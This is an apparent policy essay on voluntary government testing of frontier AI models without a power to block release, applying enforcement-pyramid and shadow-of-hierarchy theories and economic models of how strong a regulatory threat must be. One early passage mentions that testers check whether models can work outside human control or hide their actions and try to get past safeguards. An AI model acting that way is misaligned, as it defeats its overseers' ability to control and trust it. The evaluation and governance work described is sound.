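# Responsive regulation and the shadow of hierarchy in AI testing without a power to block release

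## The two theories: enforcement pyramids and the shadow of hierarchy

Government bodies sometimes test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before the company releases it. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in Britain by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Neither has a veto, which here means the legal power to block or delay a release. If the testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, they can warn the company and ask for changes, but nothing in the testing arrangement prevents the company from releasing the model anyway.

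Testing takes up engineers' time, can delay a launch and reveals commercial secrets to outsiders. A company may still hand over its model and act on what the testers find, partly out of conscience and partly out of self-interest, since government specialists know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies do not. Scholars of regulation, who studied the same question in coal mines and nursing homes long before AI, add that a firm often cooperates with a mild regime because it expects something worse if it refuses. Two theories develop this idea. Responsive regulation holds that a regulator should begin with persuasion, escalate when a firm does not cooperate, and ease off when it does. The shadow of hierarchy is the way negotiation or self-regulation changes when the participants know that the state could impose a binding rule instead.

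### Access without a veto

An access-only regime allows a government to test a model before release but not to block the release because of what it finds. Under a voluntary regime, the company agrees to testing, formally or informally, and can later change its mind. Under a compulsory regime, a statute requires the company to provide the model, so the government can punish it for refusing access but still cannot punish it for ignoring what the testers find.

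Compulsion also does little to prevent hollow access, which technically meets a request but is too late, too brief or too restricted to reveal much. A company can deliver a model two days before launch, or cap the number of questions testers may ask it.

The tests look for a few abilities that could cause great harm. Testers check whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, and whether it can work for long periods outside human control or hide what it is doing. They ask it expert questions, try it on practice computer networks, or compare how far novices get in a task with and without its help. They also try to get past its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For some of this work they need a version of the model without those safeguards, and they may need the company's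 engineers to explain odd results. Only the company can supply these, so the value of the tests depends heavily on how willing it is to help.

### Persuasion first, with something in reserve

Responsive regulation takes its name from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end a long dispute over whether firms obey only when they fear punishment or can be persuaded to comply. Most inspectors believed in persuasion, while most of the academics who studied them believed in punishment and suspected the inspectors of being too lenient with industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it more useful to ask when regulators should punish and when they should persuade.

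They found one answer in game theory. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz had described enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can cooperate or go straight to punishment. In a single encounter, the firm does better by evading and the regulator does better by punishing, whatever the other side does. A firm saves money by cheating when the regulator is lenient, and gains nothing by being honest when the regulator is harsh. But when the firm evades and the regulator punishes, the firm pays for lawyers and fines, the regulator spends its budget in court, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

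This changes when the same firm and regulator meet repeatedly. The regulator can then play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating when the firm stops cooperating, and forgiving when it resumes. A firm that cheats gains once but loses its easy treatment in the rounds that follow, so a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator only once. The regulator still gets the full benefit of cooperation with honest firms. The strategy is also simple enough for a firm to work out quickly. Scholz drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments between rival strategies, in which tit-for-tat often gave players their highest returns.

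Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors around coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and he did not think all firms cared only about money, as Scholz assumed. Some nursing homes did care only about profit. Others set a minimum standard of care, sometimes a dismally low one, and maximised profit once they had met it. Many charitable homes gave the best care their budgets allowed. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive changes because an inspector had persuaded them or because the law required it. The same manager could also be conscientious at one time and ruthless at another.

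Firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that relies wholly on persuasion. Relying mostly on punishment insults managers who were trying to do the right thing, and in time whole industries learn to resist and share advice on how to do it. Tit-for-tat avoids both mistakes, and Ayres and Braithwaite trust it mainly because it follows from both a theory of selfish firms and a theory of conscientious ones. They cite Chester Bowles, who worked in the US price-control office during the Second World War and estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey too, provided that the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are an administrator's impressions and should not be treated as exact, but the large middle group is the one that matters for voluntary testing.

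One type in their account seems especially close to an AI company. It behaves responsibly until the money at stake passes some threshold, then acts as if only money mattered. Frontier models cost a great deal to develop, so a company's good record on small requests may not predict how it will respond when testers ask it to postpone a major launch.

### The enforcement pyramid

Tit-for-tat offers only two responses, friendly and hostile. Ayres and Braithwaite replace the hostile one with a series of steps, drawn as an enforcement pyramid. In their main example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes civil fines, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it permanently. Each step is a rung, and the apex is the harshest sanction that a firm expects if all the milder ones fail. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end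 there.

The pyramid's rungs address a weakness that Langbein and Kerwin had found in simple bargaining. A firm that expects to negotiate over enforcement has reason to stall, even when compliance would cost it little, because stalling postpones the expense and may win concessions. Stalling is less attractive if every refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections.

Rungs also matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weaker than it looks. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a sanction as severe as taking a television station off the air is politically impossible and morally unacceptable in all but extraordinary cases, and that firms know this. They compare it to juries refusing to convict when they think a mandatory sentence is excessive. To illustrate the general problem, they imagine five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a regulator with two penalties,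 which suit C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because the public would consider either penalty too harsh for them. Both penalties are too mild for E, so a bold enough firm may decide to commit it and accept the punishment.

A company that gives testers four days with an AI model when they asked for four weeks has done something minor. If the government's only possible response is to force the model off the market, it will probably do nothing, and the company can predict this.

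Ayres and Braithwaite draw another pyramid for whole industries. At its base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state requires each firm to write its own rules, which the state ratifies and enforces. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary penalties, and the top level is regulation with automatic ones. The threat of escalation can make an industry association an ally of the regulator, because it gives the association a reason to discipline any member whose conduct might lead the state to impose a harsher regime on the whole industry.

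Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the apex of the pyramid matters a great deal even if nobody ever reaches it. In an earlier study, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and found one group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the drug regulator could keep a product off the market after a company had spent a fortune developing it. Observers described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and infer that the harsher the apex, the more a regulator can settle by talking. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their aims any better than the rest, so the inference is plausible but unproven. If it is right, an access-only regime starts at a disadvantage, because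 AI testers lack the drug regulator's power to refuse a product.

The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water-pollution inspectors who bluffed for years. Courts imposed only tiny fines on polluters, so the inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as though prosecution were bound to follow. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where a single determined firm could expose the bluff. They also describe how the head of the Australian broadcasting regulator complained publicly in 1987 that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", and they wonder whether broadcasters then took its remaining powers less seriously. AI testers have little room to bluff in this way because everyone knows they cannot block a release, so any threat that a company fears must come from elsewhere in government.

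On this theory, threats work best when regulators leave them unspoken. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has mistakenly claimed too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens a penalty, he fights back. If the auditor treats him as an honest citizen who misread the rules, he is likely to apologise and pay, though he knows what the tax office could do to him. Psychological experiments lend some support to this. In more than fifty studies, rewards, deadlines and surveillance that felt controlling tended to reduce people's own motivation. But much of the related research used children and college students, so it may not apply to a board deciding whether to launch a product. Ayres and Braithwaite's bad example is the US workplace-safety agency of the 1980s, whose inspectors constantly issued small fines with no serious sanction behind them, and so lost firms'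 goodwill without making them afraid.

### The shadow of hierarchy

The other theory comes from political science, mainly from the work of Fritz Scharpf and Renate Mayntz in Germany. "Hierarchy" here means the state's ability to impose a decision by law or executive order. People negotiate differently when someone above them can decide the matter without their consent, and firms discussing voluntary standards with a government are nearly always in that position.

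Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008) introduced a set of European case studies on the subject. A legislative threat is an expectation that a law will follow if firms do not act on their own. In Héritier and Lehmkuhl's account, a firm's response depends on how likely it thinks the law is and what it thinks the law would contain.

Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, explains why the threat of government intervention matters both before and after firms agree to regulate themselves. Self-regulation costs money, and firms have no duty to serve the public, so without a threat they seldom agree to much. Once they have agreed, each firm is tempted to break its promise quietly and let its competitors bear the expense, and industry associations can rarely punish members who do this. A government that can step in gives firms more reason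 to agree and makes it riskier for them to cheat.

The plastics and paper industries in Europe illustrate both stages. In Héritier and Sandra Eckert's study, makers of the plastic PVC began to regulate themselves when the European Commission threatened legislation, and the paper industry did so when it faced tighter versions of existing law. The Commission did not then closely monitor how either industry carried out its promises. The PVC programme performed poorly as a result, while the paper programme did better because market incentives strongly favoured recycling. A legislative threat can therefore produce an agreement without producing the conduct it describes. Likewise, a signed AI testing agreement may not lead to tests that find anything.

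Disagreement inside a government also weakens the threat of legislation. In the same case, the Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that this split made the threat less credible. A company that sees one ministry calling for an AI law and another promising to prevent it will take the threat less seriously.

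Börzel concludes that a state too weak to legislate has the greatest need of self-regulation but, paradoxically, is the least likely to get it. Firms become more willing to cooperate as the state's power to impose rules grows, but governments become less willing, because a government that can easily impose what it wants has little need to bargain. Voluntary arrangements therefore work best under what she calls a medium shadow of hierarchy, where the state is strong enough to worry firms but not so strong that it can do without them. They fail where the state is very weak, because firms have nothing to fear and officials worry that companies with more money and expertise will end up controlling them.

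Börzel was thinking mainly of poor countries and states in transition. The United States and Britain are not weak states in her sense, but a rich country can be weak in one field. She notes that unstable majorities and frequent changes of government make firms doubt that a state will carry through costly policies. A legislature that has argued about AI for years without passing a law gives firms similar reason to doubt.

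Other pressures can sometimes replace the missing threat. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that researchers had overlooked such substitutes, and Börzel lists several. Companies sometimes provide a public good because they need it and nobody else will supply it, as multinational firms in South Africa did when they paid for HIV programmes. The government of a company's home country may hold it to standards that the local government cannot enforce. Campaigners can damage a well-known brand. Each has a possible counterpart in AI. For example, a company may want outside testing because a disaster at any laboratory would hurt the whole industry, or it may fear a foreign market's laws more than those of its home country. Börzel leaves open how far such pressures can replace a capable state.

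### Where the theories differ

Responsive regulation describes an agency that deals with the same firm repeatedly. It knows the firm, sees what it does, can respond within weeks, and can relent when the firm behaves better. The shadow of hierarchy describes a legislature facing an industry. A legislature acts slowly and may act only once. It can threaten to tighten a statute, but it cannot easily repeal one the following year to reward better behaviour.

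The two theories also differ in who bears the penalty. An agency usually sanctions only the firm that refused, for example by ending a contract, while a new statute applies to every firm in the industry, whichever one prompted it. Under a legislative threat, a company that turns testers away keeps the whole benefit of doing so but shares the eventual burden with its competitors, including those that cooperated. Such a threat therefore often influences an industry association more than it influences any single member. The two theories partly overlap here, because Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for whole industries.

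Understanding access-only regimes for AI requires both theories, because the testing body holds only the lowest levels of the enforcement pyramid. It can ask, advise and perhaps complain in public. Other departments or parliament control contracts, export rules and legislation. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that any agency's real power depends on prosecutors, courts and politicians, and that sophisticated firms understand this. An AI testing body depends almost entirely on others for its power. A company has to judge whether officials who never saw the test will care about its refusal and think it worthwhile to act. The threat is credible if the company believes that they have the power and would use it.

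### Objections and replies

Tit-for-tat depends on repeated encounters, and many regulators meet a firm only once. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a selfish firm will cheat if it expects no second meeting. They add that punishing every such firm would be too expensive, so even here persuasion may be worth trying for lesser offences. Frontier AI looks more favourable to tit-for-tat, since a small number of companies release new models several times a year. Each release can count as an episode in a longer relationship, as each nursing home inspection did. But a company that believes its next model will decide the whole race is close to playing a single round, and will care little about the promise of gentler treatment later.

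Close and repeated contact also raises the risk of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian agencies were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in one industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting, and when many of those inspectors had worked in the industry. The same conditions favour capture, and all of them could be present in AI testing. *Responsive Regulation* proposes bringing in a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, that can see what the regulator sees and object, but this is hard to arrange when the test results concern weapons.

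Patience can also be the wrong policy when one mistake could kill many people. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) argues that regulators should normally start with a conversation, even after safety breaches at a nuclear power station, but may override this presumption for compelling reasons. He also allows for managers who are willing to comply but not competent to, for whom the remedy is removal from the job or loss of the licence. An access-only regime can start at the base of the pyramid like any other, but it cannot remove managers, revoke licences or skip to the top in an emergency.

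Other critics worry that escalation breeds resistance, and Braithwaite has come to agree with much of this. In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, which is mostly about crime, Braithwaite (2018) judges that under most conditions threats provoke more defiance than deterrence. He would still keep severe sanctions, but would escalate slowly, rarely reach the top of the pyramid, and increase both help and pressure at each step. It is uncertain how far findings about individual offenders apply to corporations. Companies have lawyers who can calm them down, but they also have the resources to resist a regulator through years of litigation.

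Firms may also misread the signals, taking an agency's patience for weakness or its firmness for vindictiveness. Braithwaite mentions tax audits that were meant to deter hardened cheats but taught them how much they could get away with. The British legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators should respond not only to a firm's attitude but also to how it thinks and operates, the institutions around the regulator, and the way different regulatory tools interact. Braithwaite's answer to misread signals is to announce the next step in advance. For example, an inspector tells a manager that there will be no penalty this time, but that she will have to stop the production line if the fault is back on her next visit. A manager who has accepted those terms is more likely to think the sanction fair when it comes. AI testers can seldom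 give such a warning, because they do not decide the next step.

The last difficulty is unequal power, because some firms are richer and better informed than the agencies that oversee them. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesise that a government's control weakens as the technology grows more complex. Braithwaite addresses the problem in developing countries, which often lack the means to impose the severe sanctions his theory requires. He proposes that a state too weak to confront a powerful corporation alone should bring in more partners at each step, which he calls a pyramid of networked escalation on a web page about the theory. Campaign groups can organise boycotts or go to court themselves. In the 2005 paper he also proposes paying insiders to come forward. A whistle-blower who prosecutes a law-breaking employer would keep a quarter of the penalty. Testers without a veto are in a similar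 position to the weak state, because others control most of the means they could use to put pressure on a company.

### Possible rungs behind a request to test

The steps below run roughly from mild to harsh. No government has committed itself to climbing them in this order.

- The testers tell the company privately what they found and ask for changes.
- The government stops sharing its own expertise and threat intelligence with a company that will not cooperate.
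- The government publishes its findings, or names the company that refused access.
- An agency uses existing legal powers to demand documents and answers from the company.
- Government departments stop buying from the company.
- The legislature makes testing compulsory for every developer of frontier models, still without a veto.
- The government turns an existing law against a particular model, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.
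- The legislature creates a veto, so that no company may release a frontier model without permission.

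## How strong a threat must be before a firm opens its models

Whether a company lets government testers examine a new AI model depends on how much trouble access would cause, how bad the likely penalty is, and how much a refusal would change the chance of that penalty. Economists worked out most of this reasoning around 2000, when they studied voluntary agreements in which firms promised to cut pollution in the hope of avoiding a law or a tax.

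### One firm and one possible law

The simplest case has one polluter and one regulator. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, assumed that if the two fail to agree on pollution cuts, a law will follow with some fixed probability. If the law would cost the firm $100m and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, waiting for it costs the firm $40m on average, so the firm is better off with any agreement that costs less. Segerson and Miceli showed that with one firm, there is always a bargain that suits both sides. The firm generally promises more as the law becomes more likely, and if the law is likely enough, the firm may cut pollution by the amount that is best for society.

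In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) explain why a bargain is always available in a similar model. Each further cut in pollution costs more than the one before, so the firm prefers a moderate cut that is certain to a gamble between no cut and a severe one. The regulator also prefers certainty, and an agreement saves it the effort of getting a law passed. Usually a range of targets would satisfy both, and their bargaining strength determines which one they choose.

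For AI testing, this suggests that the strength of the threat affects both whether a company gives access and how much. A company might offer testers two days with the finished product if it thinks a law is unlikely, but a month and a version without safeguards if it thinks a law is close.

Firms sometimes act before anyone has asked them to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that consumers who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. If firms restrain themselves, consumers have less to gain from a law and may not bother to organise, so firms have reason to do just enough to prevent a campaign. An AI company might invite testers in for the same reason, and how much access it gave them would then depend on how easily its critics could organise.

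These economists mostly assume that a successful agreement removes the threat. AI companies cannot count on that, because a legislature may pass a law even if they all cooperate. In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck examined ten cases and observed that such a threat always contains an implied promise that legislators will drop the law if the firms do what they ask. A company that does not believe the promise has little reason to cooperate, however much it fears the law.

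A company deciding whether to open its models should consider how much refusing would raise the chance of a law passing. If a law has a 60 per cent chance of passing when the company cooperates and 62 per cent when it refuses, refusing adds only 2 percentage points. The company has more reason to cooperate if refusing would raise the chance from 5 to 20 per cent, an increase of 15 points.

### A worked example

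In an illustrative example, giving access costs a company $20m, after subtracting what it gains from the testers' advice and a better reputation. The sanction it fears, perhaps the loss of government contracts, would cost $200m. If refusing raises the chance of the sanction by 15 percentage points, refusal costs the company an average of $30m (15 per cent of $200m). This is more than the $20m cost of access, so the company agrees. It would refuse if the chance rose by less than 10 points.

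No executive knows such probabilities to the nearest percentage point, and two companies may judge the same government very differently. The calculation also assumes that a company cares only about average losses. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $200m would pay more than $30m to avoid a 15 per cent chance of that loss. Companies that want outside testing anyway need no threat, because their net cost of access is zero or less.

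### When the penalty falls on the whole industry

Now suppose the sanction is a law that would cost every leading developer $200m. Legislators look at the industry as a whole, so one company's refusal may raise the chance of the law by only 3 percentage points. Refusal then has an expected cost of $6m and saves the company $20m, so it refuses.

If there are five such companies and each refusal adds 3 points to the chance of the law, five refusals raise it by 15 points and each company loses $30m on average. If all five give access, each pays only $20m. All five would be better off giving access, but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do, because its refusal costs it only $6m in expected damage and costs its four competitors a total of $24m. Economists call this free-riding, and Segerson and Miceli found that it can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

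Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their smallest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of no more than 16 units and will otherwise tax both firms at $4 a unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, they avoid the tax and keep $96 each. If only one firm volunteers, it can still meet the target by cutting to 6 units. It then keeps $84, which is more than it would keep under the tax, while the other firm does nothing and keeps $100.

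The idle firm has no reason to help, since helping would reduce its profit from $100 to $96. The volunteer stays because leaving would bring the tax and reduce its profit from $84 to $64. The agreement therefore survives with one firm doing all the work. Dawson and Segerson proved that, with any number of identical firms, some group will always meet the target. It is the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. Each member stays because the agreement would collapse if it left.

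Dawson and Segerson also found that if no firm would gain by meeting the target alone, the industry can get stuck with nobody volunteering. They think firms might be expected to avoid this, since none would lose and some would gain from an agreement. That may be optimistic for companies that distrust each other.

Their volunteers stay in the agreement because the target is exact and the tax is certain. When one of them leaves, the chance of the tax rises from zero to 100 per cent, whereas a refusal in the AI example changed the chance of a law by 3 percentage points. A government could try to create the same conditions by passing a law that takes effect unless at least four of the five leading companies open their models by a set date. Once exactly four had agreed, each would know that withdrawing would certainly cost it $200m.

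In a pollution agreement, volunteers can make up for a free rider by cutting more of their own emissions. But testers cannot find out what one company's model can do by spending longer on another's, and the company that stays out may be the one with something to hide. The government therefore wants all five companies to take part. If it sets the threshold at five, though, any one of them can prevent it from being met, including the most reluctant. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) analysed negotiations between a regulator and several firms and found a "toughest firm principle", by which the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If AI companies negotiated jointly, the terms of testing might end up close to whatever the least willing company would accept.

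A sanction on only the firm that refuses avoids most of these difficulties, because that firm bears the whole penalty. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in an earlier version of *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, mention real programmes in which a firm can escape a tax by joining, but they leave them out of their analysis. In the AI example, a $200m penalty on one company is enough to make it open its models if refusing raises the probability of the penalty by 15 points, but a $200m penalty on every company is not enough if refusing raises the probability by 3 points, even though the industry as a whole would lose five times as much.

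### What the testers might find

A polluter knows roughly what it will cost to fit a filter, but an AI company does not know what it will cost to give testers access, because they may discover something damaging. If they find that the model helps people make biological weapons, for instance, the company might have to delay the launch, retrain the model or explain itself to worried customers. If it releases the model anyway and someone misuses it, the testers' finding may also count against it in court.

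Suppose testing has a 10 per cent chance of producing a finding that costs the company $300m. This adds an expected $30m to the cost of access, bringing the total to $50m. The earlier threat, a 15-point rise in the chance of the $200m sanction, is worth only $30m and is no longer enough. The company will agree only if refusal raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points.

In general, a company that cares only about its average losses gives access when:

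**rise in the chance of the sanction × cost of the sanction > net cost of access + (chance of a damaging finding × cost of that finding)**

For a firm to open its models, the expected penalty for refusing must exceed the cost of access plus the expected penalty for what testing reveals. The second penalty should include only losses that testing itself causes. If users would discover a flaw within a week of release, the company loses little if testers find it first, and may save money by fixing it early. The second penalty is largest for flaws that might otherwise stay hidden for years, which are also the ones that outsiders most need testers to find.

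A company usually has some idea of what testers will find. If it puts the chance of a damaging finding at 40 per cent, its expected cost is $120m from findings and $140m in total. It would then open its models only if refusing raised the chance of a $200m sanction by at least 70 percentage points. If it puts the chance of a damaging finding above 60 per cent, even a certain sanction would not persuade it. The companies with the most worrying models therefore have the strongest reason to refuse. A threat may have no effect on the company that matters most, even if officials are satisfied with it because most companies cooperate.

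If officials treat a refusal as a sign that the company has something to hide, they may become more willing to punish it. They can learn most from a refusal when nearly all companies give access, and much less when several refuse because testing is slow or they distrust the government with their secrets.

Companies have less to fear from giving testers access if the testers cannot block a release, although such testers can also do less about a dangerous model. If testers could block a release, and a blocked release cost the company $1bn, a 10 per cent chance of a damaging finding would add $100m to the expected cost of access. Refusal would then have to raise the chance of the sanction by 60 percentage points, instead of 25, before the company would open its models. A government can reduce the fear further by keeping findings confidential or by offering immunity to those who report problems,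 but secrecy also removes some of the pressure to fix what testers find.

### Why companies offer hollow access

In practice, the company can offer hollow access as well as the two options considered so far, full access and none. Hollow access is less of a burden on the company and gives testers less chance of finding anything, and officials may not realise how much they are missing.

Suppose that hollow access costs the company $5m and cuts the chance of a damaging finding to 1 per cent, a remaining risk with an expected cost of $3m. Some officials notice and complain, which raises the chance of the sanction by 2 percentage points and adds another $4m in expected costs. The table compares the company's choices under a weak threat, where refusal raises the chance of the sanction by 15 points, and a strong one, where refusal raises it by 40 points.

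| Choice | Net cost of access | Expected cost of findings | Expected sanction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $20m | $30m | none | $50m |
| Hollow access | $5m | $3m | $4m | $12m |
| Refusal, weak threat | none | none | $30m | $30m |
| Refusal, strong threat | none | none | $80m | $80m |

The strong threat makes refusal a worse choice than full access. But hollow access is the cheapest choice under both threats, so the government will get full access only if it punishes hollow access as well as outright refusal. In this example, full access costs $42m more than hollow access before any sanction, so hollow access would have to raise the chance of the sanction by at least 21 percentage points. That is hard if officials cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one. A good first step would be for testers to record what they asked for, when they received it and what they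 could not check.

Economists have analysed a similar problem with broken promises. Almost no voluntary agreement on pollution is legally binding, so a regulator can punish a firm that breaks one only by seeking a law later. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, writes the firm's decision as a condition:

**C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]**

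Here C(B) is the cost of keeping the promise, C(L) is the cost of obeying the law that would follow, and x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken that law. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the firm gives to later costs. A patient firm has a δ close to 1 and keeps most promises, while an impatient firm may sign an agreement it never intends to honour in order to postpone the law.

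An AI company that expects the next two years to decide which firms survive has good reason to give later losses less weight. If it treats a $200m loss two years away as equal to a $100m loss today, the 25-point rise needed for full access becomes 50 points. Such a company may readily sign a testing agreement and then give testers very little, since signing gains it time and requires almost nothing of it.

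### Whether the government would go through with it

All these calculations depend on what the company expects the government to do. Once the company has refused access, the government will impose a sanction only if it expects to gain more than it loses. The gains might include better access next time and a warning to other companies. The losses might include a court case, a quarrel with the company's supporters and months of officials' time. The company can estimate these gains and losses too, and will ignore a threat if it thinks carrying it out would leave the government worse off.

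Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise it by gathering evidence, persuading legislators and putting other policies aside. Each extra percentage point takes more effort than the last, and the regulator stops when the benefit of a further increase no longer justifies the effort. The benefit depends on how much better the law would be than what the firm already does, so voluntary action by the firm makes the regulator less inclined to seek a law.

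Voluntary action can be harmful if it weakens the threat of a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's analysis, a firm that cleans up a little before negotiating with the regulator weakens that threat, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing beforehand. If the regulator could only legislate and could not make agreements, the same early effort would benefit society. The result depends on the regulator being able to change the chance of a law. When Fleckinger and Glachant assumed instead that it could change only how strict the law would be, the early effort made no difference to society. For AI, the argument suggests some caution about companies that publish their own safety tests. The tests may be useful, but they also leave officials with less to gain from a law on access, so the company may be able to give outside testers less access.

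Competition with other countries can weaken the threat further. If a sanction delays a company's next model by six months, a government that believes it is in a race will see the delay as its own loss. The government may also lose a military supplier. In an economy that relies heavily on AI investment, a harsh measure against one large developer could also frighten investors away from the others, reducing tax revenue and employment. Officials already know this, so the company doesn't need to mention it.

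Harsher sanctions usually hurt the government more too, so it is less likely to use them. If refusal raises the chance of a $200m sanction by 15 percentage points, the expected cost to the company is $30m. A ban on sales that would cost the company $2bn is a weaker threat if refusal raises its chance by only 1 point, because the expected cost is then $20m. Lobbying also makes harsher sanctions less likely, because firms fight hardest against the laws that would hurt them most. Fleckinger and Glachant mention an earlier model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell in which stricter laws are less likely to pass for this reason.

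A race does not always protect companies, however. Officials who think of AI as a military technology may accept some delay to find out what a new model can do. They may also worry that a foreign government will steal a powerful model before their own specialists have examined it. The threat then depends on which officials have the final say, since a trade ministry may see testing as an obstacle and a security agency may see it as a source of intelligence.

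A voluntary agreement can arise without a credible threat. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary programmes when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Officials then offer publicity and a little technical help because they have nothing stronger. An AI testing agreement signed just after a legislature has rejected a testing law may be of this kind.

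Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that unenforceable agreements may do more good than legislation when lobbyists have great influence over the legislature, provided that neither the firm nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. If lobbyists would remove most of a law's content anyway, the government gives up little by not passing it. The condition about not heavily discounting the future is the difficult one for AI companies to meet.

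### Making the threat harder to abandon

Halfteck considers several things that could make a legislative threat credible. Legislators can commit themselves in advance, so that backing down would embarrass them. They can build a reputation for carrying out threats. Emotion may also help, since an angry legislator may punish a company even when a calmer one would decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

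A legislature can also strengthen a threat by delegating the power to punish to an agency that has less to lose from using it, much as many governments leave interest rates to a central bank. A finance minister may hesitate to penalise a company whose shares are widely held by pension funds. The head of a safety agency, whom the public will blame if a dangerous model goes untested, has more reason to act. Delegation works only if the agency is independent, because companies will appeal to any minister who can overrule it or cut its budget.

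An automatic trigger goes further by removing the decision altogether. The legislature passes the law now, but it takes effect only if companies fail to meet a stated condition. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, modelled a policy of this type for polluted farm runoff. Farmers first try to meet an environmental goal voluntarily, and if they miss it they face a tax based on the overall level of pollution. An AI law could make testing compulsory for every developer if any leading company released a model without giving testers thirty days with it. After a refusal, companies that wanted to avoid compulsory testing would have to get the law repealed, which is usually harder than blocking a new one.

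Halfteck recommends postponed and conditional laws partly because he objects to informal threats. A powerful legislator can use a threat to change how an industry behaves without winning a vote, facing a president's veto or giving a court anything to review. Halfteck accepts that such threats can work better than ordinary legislation in the short term, but concludes that their long-term damage to democracy always outweighs the benefit. That conclusion seems too strong for a mild request to let testers examine a product, but the objection is serious when officials use the prospect of a law to obtain something the legislature has considered and refused.

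Triggers also have weaknesses. A condition must be clear enough for everyone to see whether a company has met it, but a clear condition is easy to meet in form only. For example, a company can give testers exactly the required thirty days with a restricted version of its model and then answer their questions slowly. A vaguer condition, such as "meaningful access", would rule this out, but someone would have to decide whether the access was meaningful, and the company could pressure whoever made that decision. The trigger might also take effect when the government badly wanted to avoid it, perhaps during a financial crisis or just after a rival country had announced a better model. Legislators could then suspend the law, and a company that expects them to do so will take the threat less seriously.

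## Chemical, power and other voluntary programmes: what a threat of regulation changed

Researchers have tested these theories mostly on American factories, because many of them have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year since 1987. The reports let economists compare plants that promised to pollute less with similar plants that did not. In several of the best-known programmes, joining made little or no difference to pollution. The threat of regulation seems to have mattered more, though it did more to get firms to join than to make them keep their promises.

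### Promises without penalties

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that an industry as a whole often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. One chemical company's accident could bring stricter rules for all, so the industry's trade association made every member adopt the programme.

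Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. For example, a firm required to keep reducing its waste could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms were more likely to join the industry's voluntary programme if they were large, well known, or polluted more than was normal for their line of business. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points,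 while members' rose by less than 2.

Members also improved more slowly relative to their own part of the industry. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme.

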